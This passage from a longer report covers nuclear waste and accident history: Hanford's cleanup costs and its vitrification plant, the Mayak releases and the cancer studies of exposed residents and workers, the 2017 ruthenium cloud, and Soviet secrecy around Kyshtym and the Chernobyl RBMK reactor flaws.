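The estimated cost of cleaning up Hanford's tank waste works out to about $3,300 a gallon. The estimate should fall once it includes a recent agreement to use cement for some of the waste. The completion dates are also uncertain. The cleanup office expects to finish all its sites by 2122, yet its own data show work on Hanford's central plateau continuing until 2126. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) projects that Hanford will be finished by 2086, but only if Congress provides enough money to meet every deadline. The state put the amount needed for 2026 at $6.15 billion, about twice the roughly $3 billion a year that ENR reports for the site.

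The total is uncertain. The department's auditors, KPMG, declined to give it a clean opinion and found $66.1 billion of environmental estimates unsupported or inaccurate. The total also leaves out the cost of cleaning places where no workable method exists, and of some monitoring after 2100, but GAO thinks cheaper methods could save more than $100 billion.

Despite decades of spending on cleanup, the federal government's liability for all its contaminated sites rose from $212 billion in 1997 to $666 billion in 2024. Most of it belongs to the Department of Energy. Inflation explains a little under half of the increase. The rest came from work that turned out larger, slower or harder than officials had estimated.

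The people who supervise the cleanup are also leaving. DOE's cleanup office had 856 federal employees at the end of fiscal year 2025 and needed more than 1,500, according to E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup*. The sites need more than $1.5 billion in repairs, nearly two-thirds of it at Savannah River and Hanford, E&E News reports.

Old waste can still cause accidents. In 2014 a drum burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico for plutonium-contaminated waste, because materials packed together inside it reacted. Disposal stopped until 2017. To return to full operation, the repository needed a new ventilation system, which cost $485 million and took until March 2025 to complete.

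### Hanford's glass plant

Hanford's plant for turning tank waste into glass started treating waste in October 2025, after more than 20 years of construction. It met a court-ordered deadline of October 15, according to the Department of Energy's *The Hanford Site Begins Solidifying Tank Waste in Glass* (2025). The plant mixes waste with glass-making minerals, melts them at 2,100 degrees Fahrenheit and pours the molten glass into steel containers. Because the waste varies, each batch of roughly 9,000 gallons needs its own recipe, which software now produces in less than two hours, according to PNNL (2026), a Department of Energy laboratory.

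Bechtel, which built the plant, announced in May 2026 that it had treated 100,000 gallons, and in October that it had treated 250,000. The plant averaged about 1,000 gallons a day between the two dates, a fifth of the planned 5,300. At the rate of the first year, treating 54 million gallons would take more than 200 years. The plant was still in its testing phase, so a slow start is not surprising, but Beaver (2026) warned in *Vit plant continues hot commissioning* that full operation could be years away.

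The plant so far treats only the less radioactive part of the waste. Engineers are still designing the building for the rest, which officials think could cost up to $14 billion in addition to the $18.5 billion for the present project. In January 2025 the Department of Energy, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency agreed on a plan to turn weakly radioactive waste from 22 tanks into cement and ship it elsewhere. The department has since sought permit changes for what it calls a "glass plus grout" strategy, according to its *Event Calendar*.

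### Why the costs were put off

The first cause was the war, because Hanford's planners put off dealing with the waste to avoid delaying the bomb. That choice was defensible for two years, but the government kept the same approach for decades as the Cold War brought more reactors and higher production targets. Managers had to meet a quota for producing plutonium but had no quota for emptying the waste tanks.

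Storage was also cheap, and everyone could call it temporary. A new tank solved the problem for that budget year, while a treatment plant would have competed with weapons for money. Neighbors could do little. Secrecy kept them from knowing what the plants released, the law shielded the government from most lawsuits over its policy decisions, and indemnity protected the contractors. The department maintained that a major federal waste law did not apply to its weapons plants until a court ruled otherwise in 1984.

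Defenders of the program argue, with some justification, that it is unfair to judge the 1940s by today's standards. Private chemical companies also dumped waste in rivers and pits, and doctors accepted much higher radiation doses than they do now. Scientists knew that iodine collects in the thyroid, but few understood before the 1950s how much of it reached children through milk. After the war, Hanford's own health staff pressed for longer cooling times and got them, and iodine releases fell steeply.

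The defense is much weaker for the tanks and the soil. In 1948 an advisory board told the Atomic Energy Commission that its waste disposal methods would present the gravest of problems if continued for decades. In 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee criticized putting radioactive liquid into the ground at the commission's sites. The commission kept the committee's report from the public until 1970.

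Better methods were available at the time, and other sites in the program used them. In Idaho, the commission stored acidic waste in stainless steel tanks and began turning it into dry granules in 1963. At Savannah River, even the first tanks, from the early 1950s, had a steel pan underneath to catch leaks, and very little of the leaked waste reached the soil. Hanford's engineers had a reason to do less, since the site is a desert and the groundwater lies deep below the tanks. But the commission kept building tanks there without a second liner until 1964, eight years after it first suspected a leak.

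## Radioactive releases from the Soviet Mayak complex

Mayak, the Soviet Union's first plutonium complex, is about 15 kilometers east of Kyshtym in the southern Urals. Its first reactor started in June 1948, and by early 1949 its chemical plant was separating plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Like Hanford, Mayak produced more radioactive liquid than it could store safely. Managers sent most of the early waste into a river, then began storing waste in an open lake. From 1953 they kept the most radioactive liquid in steel tanks, one of which exploded in 1957.

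| Source | Kind of release | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Techa River, 1949–1956 | Deliberate discharge | About 100 PBq |
| Lake Karachay, from 1951 | Open storage that failed | About 4,400 PBq in the lake by 1990; wind spread 0.022 PBq in 1967 |
| Waste tank, September 1957 | Accident | About 740 PBq, of which 74 PBq left the site |

A petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion becquerels, or about 27,000 curies. Lake Karachay came to hold more than 40 times as much radioactivity as the Techa River received, but many more people received large doses from the river because they drank its water.

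### The Techa River

Mayak's first managers had little tank space and orders to make plutonium quickly, and they expected the Techa to dilute the waste and carry it away. But the Techa is a small river, and the Columbia at Hanford carries hundreds of times as much water. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993), an American environmental group's study that uses an old code name for Mayak, reports that 99 percent of the radioactivity settled within 35 kilometers of the plant.

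About 98 percent of the discharge took place between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008), published by Norway's radiation protection authority. It included about 12 PBq of strontium-90 and 13 PBq of cesium-137. Strontium was the greater danger to people who drank the water, because the body treats it like calcium and stores it in bone, where it irradiates the marrow for years.

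Some 28,000 people lived in 38 villages along the river. Nobody had warned them about the radiation, and many used the river as their main source of drinking water, partly because water from the few wells tasted worse. In the summer of 1951, surveyors measured radiation in Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometers downstream. Parts of the riverbank gave off 5 roentgens an hour, or roughly 0.05 sieverts, so a person received more radiation in an hour there than from ten years of natural exposure. Levels were as high as 3.5 roentgens an hour in garden plots near the river but normal in the streets. People's doses therefore depended heavily on how much time they spent by the river and where they got their water.

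Officials banned the use of river water in Metlino that August and diverted the waste to Lake Karachay in September, but they did not move the village until 1956. Other villages got wells in 1953 and 1954. Officials moved about 7,500 people from some 20 villages between 1953 and 1961, too late to prevent most of the harm. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) reports that residents took in 95 percent of their strontium-90 between 1950 and 1953. Providing clean wells in 1950 would have helped residents much more than rehousing them in 1956. Cochran and colleagues put the average dose in Metlino at about 1.4 sieverts.

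Between 1951 and 1964 engineers built four dams to hold back contaminated water and sediment. Officials also fenced off the floodplain, but farmers cut the fences to let their animals reach the river. In Muslyumovo, a village 78 kilometers downstream, children were reportedly still receiving 5 to 10 millisieverts a year in 1991, a few times the natural level. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, began resettling the village only in 2008 and moved people just two kilometers, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2017).

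### Lake Karachay

Lake Karachay was a natural lake of 45 hectares, two to three meters deep, with no outlet stream. Storing waste there kept most new waste out of the Techa. From 1953, the steel tanks retained much of the strontium as sludge, and operators sent the remaining cesium-rich liquid to the lake. In 1992 they were still adding waste at a rate of 800,000 curies a year, partly to keep the lake bed under water.

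By 1990 Lake Karachay held about 120 million curies, nearly all of it cesium-137 and strontium-90. That was roughly 45 times as much of those two isotopes as the Chernobyl accident released. A person on the shore near the discharge point would have received a lethal dose within an hour.

The open lake could contain the waste only while its bed stayed wet and did not leak. In 1967, after a dry winter, the water level fell and wind blew dust from the exposed bed up to 75 kilometers. Cochran and colleagues also blame a hot summer, but Standring and colleagues say the dust blew between April 10 and May 15, before summer. The wind spread about 600 curies (22 terabecquerels) of radioactivity over at least 1,800 square kilometers where 41,500 people lived. The 4,800 people living closest received an average external dose of about 13 millisieverts, equal to a few years of natural radiation. Much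 of the dust fell on land that the 1957 explosion had already contaminated.

Mayak then began to fill in the lake. Workers sank hollow concrete blocks, each a meter across and open on one side, and covered them with rock and soil. The blocks trapped the sediment, which the rock would otherwise have pushed to the surface. The lake shrank from 51 hectares in 1962 to 15 in 1994. In the early 1990s the plan was to finish by 1995, but workers did not cover the last open water until 2015.

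Filling the lake prevents another dust storm but does not remove the waste that has already leaked. By the early 1990s, contaminated groundwater had spread up to three kilometers from the lake and reached the Mishelyak, a tributary of the Techa. The groundwater contained more than 5,000 curies of long-lived isotopes, about eight times as much as the wind had carried away in 1967.

### The explosion of September 29, 1957

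The steel tanks stood in an underground concrete trench, surrounded by water to carry away the heat from radioactive decay. Each could hold about 300 cubic meters. Mayak's process for extracting plutonium left the waste full of sodium nitrate and sodium acetate. Nitrate supplies oxygen, as it does in gunpowder, and acetate is a fuel. The two are harmless together in water but can explode when dry and hot.

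As liquid evaporated from the waste tanks, they became lighter and floated upward, which broke the seals on their pipes and let waste into the cooling water. The plant lacked the capacity to treat this water, so operators switched from continuous to occasional cooling. Some instruments had failed, and nobody could repair them because the radiation in the trench was too strong. Cooling failed in one unmonitored tank, the water boiled off, and the salts heated to about 350 degrees Celsius.

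The tank exploded at 4:20 p.m. with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT and threw its meter-thick concrete lid 25 meters. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear. It ejected 70 to 80 tons of waste containing about 740 PBq (20 million curies) of radioactivity. About 90 percent of the radioactivity fell close by. The rest, about 74 PBq, rose a kilometer into the air and drifted northeast.

This chain of events partly fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents, since few designers would have expected evaporation to contaminate the cooling water. But the tanks were not tightly coupled in his sense, because the waste heated slowly enough for operators to act if they had known its temperature. A working thermometer and a reserve supply of cooling water might have prevented the explosion.

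Over about 11 hours, the plume contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometers long, known as the East Urals Radioactive Trace. About 270,000 people lived in the 217 towns and villages where strontium-90 levels were more than twice those from worldwide bomb tests, but most received small doses. Cerium-144 and its decay product made up about two-thirds of the radioactivity. Because cerium-144 has a half-life of about nine months, radiation from the ground fell quickly, and strontium in food became the main concern after two or three years.

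The authorities responded faster than they had on the Techa, though they concealed the accident from the public for decades. They evacuated the three nearest villages, with about 1,100 people, within one to two weeks. Residents received an average bone marrow dose of about 0.57 sieverts, according to Standring and colleagues. Doctors found low blood counts among the most exposed people but no acute radiation sickness. Guards at the plant received the highest reported doses, about 1 sievert.

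Most other villagers waited much longer. Officials moved about 2,300 people after eight months and another 8,300 over the following year or so. Meanwhile, people ate the contaminated harvest of 1957. The region had only one laboratory that could test food for radioactivity, and the government did not set limits on contamination until May 1958. Inspectors withdrew only 2 or 3 percent of the food and fodder. The last villagers to leave had received almost all of their dose before they moved, so the move did little for their health. It also made their living conditions worse.

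### Cancer among the residents

Russian researchers have followed the exposed villagers for decades, working with American scientists in a joint program from 1995 to 2022. Like the Hanford thyroid study, their work compares people with higher and lower doses. They express the result as an excess relative risk, where 0.6 per gray means that a dose of one gray raises the cancer death rate by 60 percent.

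*Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston, 2024) combines the two groups of residents and gives the most precise result. *Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort (1950–2007)* (Schonfeld, Krestinina and colleagues, 2013) covers only the river villages, while *East Ural Radioactive Trace* (Silkin and Krestinina, 2022) covers the people under the plume. Two newer papers use a larger group that includes people born in the 1950s. *Риск смерти от солидных злокачественных новообразований в Уральской когорте населения* (Silkin and Krestinina, 2024) covers everyone exposed before the age of 20, and *Lung cancer mortality risk in the South Urals Population Exposed to Radiation* (Mikryukova, 2025) covers lung cancer. The groups overlap, so the results are not independent.

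| Group | People | Years | Cancer deaths | Average dose (gray) | Excess relative risk per gray (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River and plume combined | 47,950 | 1950–2016 | 3,783 | 0.037 | 0.6 (0.18 to 1.07) |
| River villages | 29,730 | 1950–2007 | 2,303 | 0.035 | 0.61 (0.04 to 1.27) |
| Under the plume | 21,384 | 1957–2014 | 1,294 | 0.036 | 0.5 (0.02 to 1.1) |
| Exposed before age 20 | 32,762 | 1950–2020 | 1,788 | 0.04 | 0.84 (0.24 to 1.55) |
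| All residents, lung cancer only | 62,592 | 1950–2020 | 925 | 0.038 | 0.94 (0.01 to 2.19) |

At the average dose, the combined estimate implies that radiation caused about 2 percent of the deaths from solid cancers (those other than leukemia and similar blood diseases). That is roughly 80 of the 3,783 deaths, with a confidence interval of about 25 to 145. Among people exposed before the age of 20, Silkin and Krestinina attribute about 72 of 1,788 deaths to radiation.

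The effect on leukemia is proportionally much larger, because strontium-90 collects in bone and the average marrow dose was about 0.28 gray. Krestinina (2024), in *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation Exposure*, gives an excess relative risk of 2.2 per gray (0.88 to 4.5), based on 86 deaths. This implies that radiation caused roughly 30 of the deaths, more than a third.

The evidence that the releases caused cancer is strongest for the Techa River. When Silkin and Krestinina left out the 2,055 people under the plume who had also lived on the Techa, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Silkin found the same for new cases of cancer in *Solid Cancer Incidence Risk among the Population Exposed in the East Urals*. Most people under the plume received low doses, so these results do not rule out cancers caused by the explosion.

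Researchers also have trouble identifying which cancers the radiation caused. In *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort*, Davis, Krestinina and colleagues (2015) found a significant effect at only two specific sites, the esophagus and the uterus. But there were too few cases of each kind of cancer to detect modest increases, and the researchers still think radiation probably raised the rates of most solid cancers.

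The dose estimates are another weakness because, as at Hanford, researchers had to reconstruct them decades later, though here they also had measurements of strontium in people's teeth and bones. Shishkina and colleagues' figures imply that a typical person's estimated stomach dose could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. The estimated risk has fallen as the dose estimates have improved and the follow-up has grown longer. For deaths from solid cancer in the river villages, it fell from 0.92 per gray in 2005 to 0.61 in 2013.

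Researchers have also lost track of many people. *The Techa River Cohort* (Kossenko, Thomas and colleagues, 2005) lists migration and missing causes of death among the study's main limitations. In Preston's combined group, about a third had moved out of the region or disappeared from the records. These losses matter most if people with high doses were more or less likely to leave than others.

The United States stopped funding the joint program after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025) report in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* that many of the program's results are still unpublished. Newer papers, such as Mikryukova's, come from a Russian government research center without American partners, so outsiders have fewer ways to check the data.

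However, the center shows little sign of having played down the danger. In *Radioepidemiological studies in the Urals* (2021), its director, Akleyev, argues that radiation received slowly is as harmful per gray as the sudden dose from an atomic bomb. The International Commission on Radiological Protection assumes that it is half as harmful. If Akleyev is right, the commission's advice underestimates the risk from slow exposure by a factor of two.

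The residents' data fit his view but do not prove it. Among atomic bomb survivors, the excess relative risk of dying from solid cancer is about 0.5 per gray, so under the commission's assumption it would be about 0.25 in the Urals. That is well below Preston's estimate of 0.6 but inside his confidence interval.

### Cancer among Mayak workers

Mayak's workers received much larger doses than most of the villagers. At the reactor, the average external dose in 1949 was 0.94 sieverts, about 19 times the annual limit that the US naval program adopted in 1967. At the chemical plant, the average was more than 0.7 sieverts a year from 1949 to 1953, but it had fallen to about 0.05 by 1957.

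*Radiation effects on mortality from solid cancers* covers 25,757 Mayak workers hired between 1948 and 1982 and followed through 2008. It leaves out cancers of the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects, to isolate the effect of gamma rays from outside the body. The other solid cancers killed 1,825 workers, and their excess relative risk was 0.16 per gray (0.07 to 0.26), according to the review *Radiation dose rate effects*. At an average dose of about 0.4 gray, this implies radiation caused roughly 110 of those deaths.

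The risk estimate for workers is about a third of that for atomic bomb survivors, which counts against Akleyev's view. It is also more precise than the estimates for villagers, because many workers had high doses and wore film badges that measured their exposure. But workers were healthy adults when the plant hired them, while the villagers included children and old people, so the true risks for the two groups may differ.

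Plutonium inside the body did more damage per gray. *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* cites an earlier study in which Sokolnikov and colleagues estimated the excess relative risk of dying from liver cancer at 2.6 per gray for men (0.7 to 6.9) and 29 for women (9.8 to 95). The intervals are wide because the researchers had plutonium doses for only 26 of the 75 workers who died of liver cancer.

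Plutonium exposure also makes it harder to measure the effect of gamma rays alone. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* describes a more recent group of 22,377 workers, about three-quarters of whom had been exposed to both. In 2005, the researchers stopped following workers who had moved away, so later results depend on those who stayed near the plant.

### Higher claims

Some published claims are far higher than these estimates. Bellona reports that people along the Techa have cancer at 3.6 times the national rate and birth defects at 25 times the rate elsewhere in Russia, but it cites no study for either figure. At an excess relative risk of 0.6 per gray, cancer rates that high would require an average dose of more than 4 gray. The highest individual stomach dose in the studies of residents is about 1.1 gray.

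The cancer studies did not count birth defects, so they cannot settle the claim of a 25-fold increase. An increase that large should be easy to confirm from hospital records. Researchers found no higher infant mortality among families who stayed on lightly contaminated land under the plume than among unexposed families. This is reassuring only about low doses, since people along the upper Techa received much higher ones.

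Counts of everyone exposed can also be misleading. Cochran and colleagues put the total at more than 400,000, which includes many people whose extra dose was small. The cancer studies cover the roughly 63,000 people in the most contaminated areas, so they miss any cancers the radiation caused among the rest, which would be too few to detect against the normal rate.

### Discharges from 2001 to 2004

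The reservoirs on the Techa still hold hundreds of millions of cubic meters of contaminated water. In 1993 Cochran and colleagues warned that the reservoirs might overflow, because Mayak had shut down most of the reactors that used and evaporated the water. Water also seeps through the last dam into channels that lead to the river.

Russian prosecutors charged Mayak's director, Vitaly Sadovnikov, over the discharge of tens of millions of cubic meters of radioactive waste water into the Techa between 2001 and 2004. He lost his job, but in 2006 a court closed the case under an amnesty for the centenary of Russia's first parliament. In the summer of 2004, strontium-90 in the river water at Muslyumovo averaged six times the level at which Russian rules call for action.

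Russian regulators say the discharges stopped in 2004. Bellona reports that environmental groups doubt this and that Rosatom answers specific allegations only with general statements that the plant and river meet official standards. Old sediment still releases strontium into the water, so a high reading downstream does not by itself prove a new discharge.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations in most European countries detected ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year. The levels were too low to harm anyone in Europe. Olivier Masson and colleagues, who published more than 1,300 measurements in 2019, used weather data to trace the cloud to the southern Urals and estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels. That is about 1/300 of the radioactivity that the 1957 explosion spread beyond the site, but 11 times that of the dust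 from Lake Karachay in 1967.

The cloud contained almost no radioactive elements other than ruthenium, which rules out a reactor accident. A plant that reprocesses used fuel could release ruthenium alone, because it turns into a gas at certain stages of reprocessing. The mix of ruthenium isotopes showed that the fuel had left a reactor only about two years earlier, which is unusually recent for reprocessing. Masson and colleagues suggested that the release came from an attempt to make a strong cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy. Mayak had a contract to supply the source and later said it could not.

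Rosatom denied any accident at its plants. In November 2017 Russia's weather service reported that ruthenium-106 at Argayash, a settlement near Mayak, had reached almost 1,000 times the previous month's level, though that level had been close to zero. A commission set up by Rosatom found no fault at Mayak and suggested that a satellite with a radioactive power source had burned up in the atmosphere. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no satellite that fitted this explanation.

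The evidence against Mayak is circumstantial but strong, because it is the only plant in the region that reprocesses used fuel. Without access to the plant's records, outside scientists cannot determine which process failed or what dose the workers received.

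## Secrecy about Kyshtym and Chernobyl

Keeping a hazard secret from foreign rivals can protect a military advantage, but keeping it from people living nearby leaves them unable to avoid the danger, and keeping it from operators of the same kind of equipment makes them more likely to repeat an accident. After the 1957 tank explosion at Mayak, usually named after the nearby town of Kyshtym, the Soviet government told neither rivals nor residents what had happened. Reactor operators also lacked facts that might have prevented the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

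### Kyshtym, 1957 to 1989

After the explosion, people in the Chelyabinsk region saw bluish-violet colors in the sky. According to Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (2012), the regional press speculated about polar lights. Officials ordered villagers to slaughter their livestock and bury their crops, but issued no statement explaining why. In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the historian Kate Brown describes soldiers in protective suits giving these orders to farming families, who did the work with bare hands and often bare feet.

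Workers in Mayak's closed city knew more than the farmers outside, and about 3,000 of them quit in the following months. Managers spent 11 million rubles reassuring the rest. The reassurance had some basis, because managers also turned contaminated vehicles away at the city gates, giving the workers more protection than the farmers had.

In 1958 and 1959, newspapers in Denmark and Austria printed vague reports of a Soviet nuclear accident, but few people noticed. The story became widely known through Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile in England. In *Two decades of dissidence* (1976), an article about scientists who opposed the Soviet government, he mentioned in passing that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals. He got the year wrong, attributed the chemical explosion to nuclear reactions, and wrote that hundreds had died.

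Sir John Hill, who headed Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "a figment of the imagination", according to a book review in the CIA's files. But Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had moved to Israel, wrote to the Jerusalem Post that he had driven through the area in 1960 and seen road signs telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometers. He wrote that only the chimneys of the houses were left.

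Medvedev then searched Soviet ecology journals. Scientists had published studies of strontium-90 in lakes, plants and animals without explaining how it got there. The contaminated areas were far too large for a deliberate experiment, and the species indicated that they were in the Urals. *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1980), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, also relied mainly on this literature, reviewing more than 150 papers. It concluded that an accident near the town of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958 had released fission products into the air. This date was only a few months off.

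The CIA had known about the Kyshtym accident for years. Rabl writes that informants and aerial photographs had given it a clear picture by 1960, and that it kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about Hanford. The CIA's internal memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978) supports part of this. It advised the agency's director against publishing an account because the agency could "get caught in the middle" of the American debate over nuclear power and waste. But it called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". If its author believed that, the CIA still lacked a clear picture of the accident two decades later.

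American government laboratories disagreed about Kyshtym. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a report for the Department of Energy, Soran and Stillman (1982) of Los Alamos accepted that the land was contaminated but denied that a waste accident had caused it. They blamed routine discharges into the Techa River and acid fumes from the plant's smokestack. They were wrong about the explosion but right that Mayak had polluted the river for years. Another American study, *Search of the Russian scientific literature*, found no sign of mass radiation casualties. Later research on the villagers supports that finding, so Medvedev's critics were probably right to doubt his death toll.

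In June 1989 Boris Nikipelov, a deputy minister at the ministry that ran Mayak, confirmed that a waste tank had exploded. The official news agency Tass reported no casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The government was still not fully open. Soviet television finished a report on radiation exposure around Mayak but held it back for a year, according to Deseret News.

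The long silence also deprived American waste operators of a warning. In the 1950s Hanford added ferrocyanide to some of its tanks, and ferrocyanide can explode with nitrate if the mixture gets dry and hot. For more than three decades, Hanford's operators did not know that a similar mixture had destroyed a Soviet tank. In 1990, a year after the Soviet Union confirmed the explosion, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to identify tanks at risk of a serious release. Tests later showed that most of the ferrocyanide had broken down harmlessly.

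### The RBMK reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type that uses graphite to slow neutrons and boiling water to carry away heat. The ministry that ran Mayak was responsible for the design, and a separate power ministry operated the Chernobyl station.

The void coefficient measures how a reactor responds when steam bubbles, or voids, replace some of its cooling water. The coefficient is positive in an RBMK, as in Hanford's graphite reactors, because the water mainly absorbs neutrons and losing it speeds up the reaction. The added heat then produces more steam. At high power, other effects kept this feedback in check.

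The design documents gave the RBMK's void coefficient as negative, but measurements at working reactors from 1973 onward showed that it became strongly positive as the fuel aged and operators removed the extra absorbers installed with a fresh core. The designers had also calculated that a reactor would shut itself down if it lost all its water. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, calculations from 1980 onward showed that losing the water could instead raise reactivity to about five times the level needed for prompt criticality, at which power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

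The control rods had a separate flaw. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of most rods to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

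The flaw was dangerous only when most of the rods were fully raised. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorbing power still in the core as an equivalent number of rods. They normally needed a margin of 26 to 30 rods, and had to shut down the reactor at 15. Studies after the accident found that with a margin of seven, pressing the emergency shutdown button would add to the reaction for the first eight seconds.

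### Leningrad and Ignalina

On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The next year, a ministry commission gave more weight to the reactor's design. It called for more work on the effect of steam and recorded a proposal for a faster shutdown system. But nobody told the real cause to the people in charge of operating the other RBMKs, and Chernobyl's staff did not know what had happened at Leningrad.

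Chernobyl had an accident in September 1982, when fuel failed in Unit 1. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors", according to documents described by Rappler (2021). A 1983 KGB report concluded that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were extremely dangerous, according to a summary in the University of Maryland's digital archive. The control room staff did not have this warning.

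The control-rod flaw appeared in late 1983 during startup tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. This time the chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would redesign the rods and allow operators to fully raise no more than 150 of the 211. He made neither change before the accident. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

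Leningrad supports the view that secrecy from operators prevents learning, but Ignalina shows that circulating a warning may not be enough. Soviet plants had also not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, which were public. Secret programs can still learn, as American and Soviet plants both greatly reduced their criticality accidents during the Cold War, when they shared little with each other. Nobody had told the RBMK operators that the reactivity margin determined whether the shutdown button worked. They thought it was there to help them keep power even across a large core. They also had no strong regulator to insist on a repair, because until 1984 the nuclear safety committee was part of the ministry responsible for the design.

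Soviet engineers may also have trusted a misleading safety record. Representatives of the institute scientifically responsible for the RBMK later wrote that years of "accident free operation of military reactors" had led people to believe that good instructions guaranteed safety. But the Soviet navy had kept its reactor accidents secret. In 1961, for example, the submarine K-19 lost reactor cooling, and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks.

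### April 26, 1986

The crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 wanted to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. The plan called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts, but shortly after midnight the power fell to about 30. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core and made it hard to raise the power again. The crew withdrew almost all the control rods, got the power up to 200 megawatts and decided to go ahead with the test.

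By then the reactivity margin was below the limit, though the operators probably did not know its value. The computer that calculated it was 50 meters from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result, and had become unreliable. The test started at 1:23 a.m. The pumps slowed, more of the water boiled, and an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons investigators have never established. Power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

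INSAG-7 concludes that the control rods were probably the decisive factor, but that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have caused much the same accident.

### Blaming the operators

On July 3, 1986, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the Chernobyl crew had broken rules but that RBMK reactors were also "potentially dangerous" by design. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that stations with these reactors had undergone 381 emergency shutdowns in five years. On July 8, the KGB issued a list of facts to classify, starting with the accident's "true causes" (*Inventory of Information Subject to Classification on Issues related to the Accident*, 1986, published in translation by the Wilson Center).

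In August, Soviet experts presented their account to an international meeting in Vienna. They blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the crew and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, found this plausible. The group and the Soviet experts jointly prepared and agreed on its report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals also emphasized human error while reassuring the public about their own reactors.

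Outside analysts soon found that the void coefficient alone did not easily reproduce the surge, and some suggested the rods as a second cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. That year a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years in prison. In 1992 the advisory group published its revised account, INSAG-7, which drew on two new Soviet investigations.

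| Claim in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule |
| The crew broke the rules by disabling the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| The crew disabled an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and that shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
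| An operator's error caused the fall to 30 megawatts | The cause is unknown |
| The crew let the reactivity margin fall too low | True, but they did not know how much it mattered for safety |

The advisory group still considered the crew's decisions "most ill judged", especially the decision to change the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in an abnormal state. But the speed of the repairs counts against the original Soviet account. Within six weeks of the accident, officials had announced plans to add absorbers, keep the rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core and double the minimum reactivity margin. Engineers had proposed similar changes to the rods years earlier.

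### Pripyat and the first warnings

Pripyat, a city of nearly 50,000 people, was about three kilometers from the reactor. The first official report to the Politburo wrongly stated that the core was being cooled and passed on the health ministry's view that evacuation was "unnecessary". Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist who wrote to the party leadership after visiting the site, thought the radiation situation in the city had been clear within an hour. He found that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow and that no evacuation plan existed. His letter is in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). Buses began taking residents away on the afternoon of April 27, about 36 hours after the explosion.

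The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only on the evening of April 28, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. The next day, 31 American tourists in Kyiv tried to buy tickets to leave early, but officials refused to sell them any, according to KGB papers described by Euromaidan Press (2021).

Some of the delay came from confusion, since the Politburo itself had received false reports. Later decisions are harder to excuse. On May 8 the health ministry raised the permitted public dose tenfold. In August a secret Politburo protocol recommended spreading contaminated meat as widely as possible around the country, in sausages and canned food made with one part contaminated meat to ten parts normal meat. Dilution reduced each person's dose, but buyers could not choose to avoid the contaminated meat.

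Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and member of parliament who copied these protocols, suspects that hospitals discharged thousands of patients because of the new dose limits. The protocols do not prove this. On May 12, only 345 of the 10,198 people in hospitals had symptoms of radiation sickness, so doctors may have had good medical reasons to send many of the others home.

### The health toll

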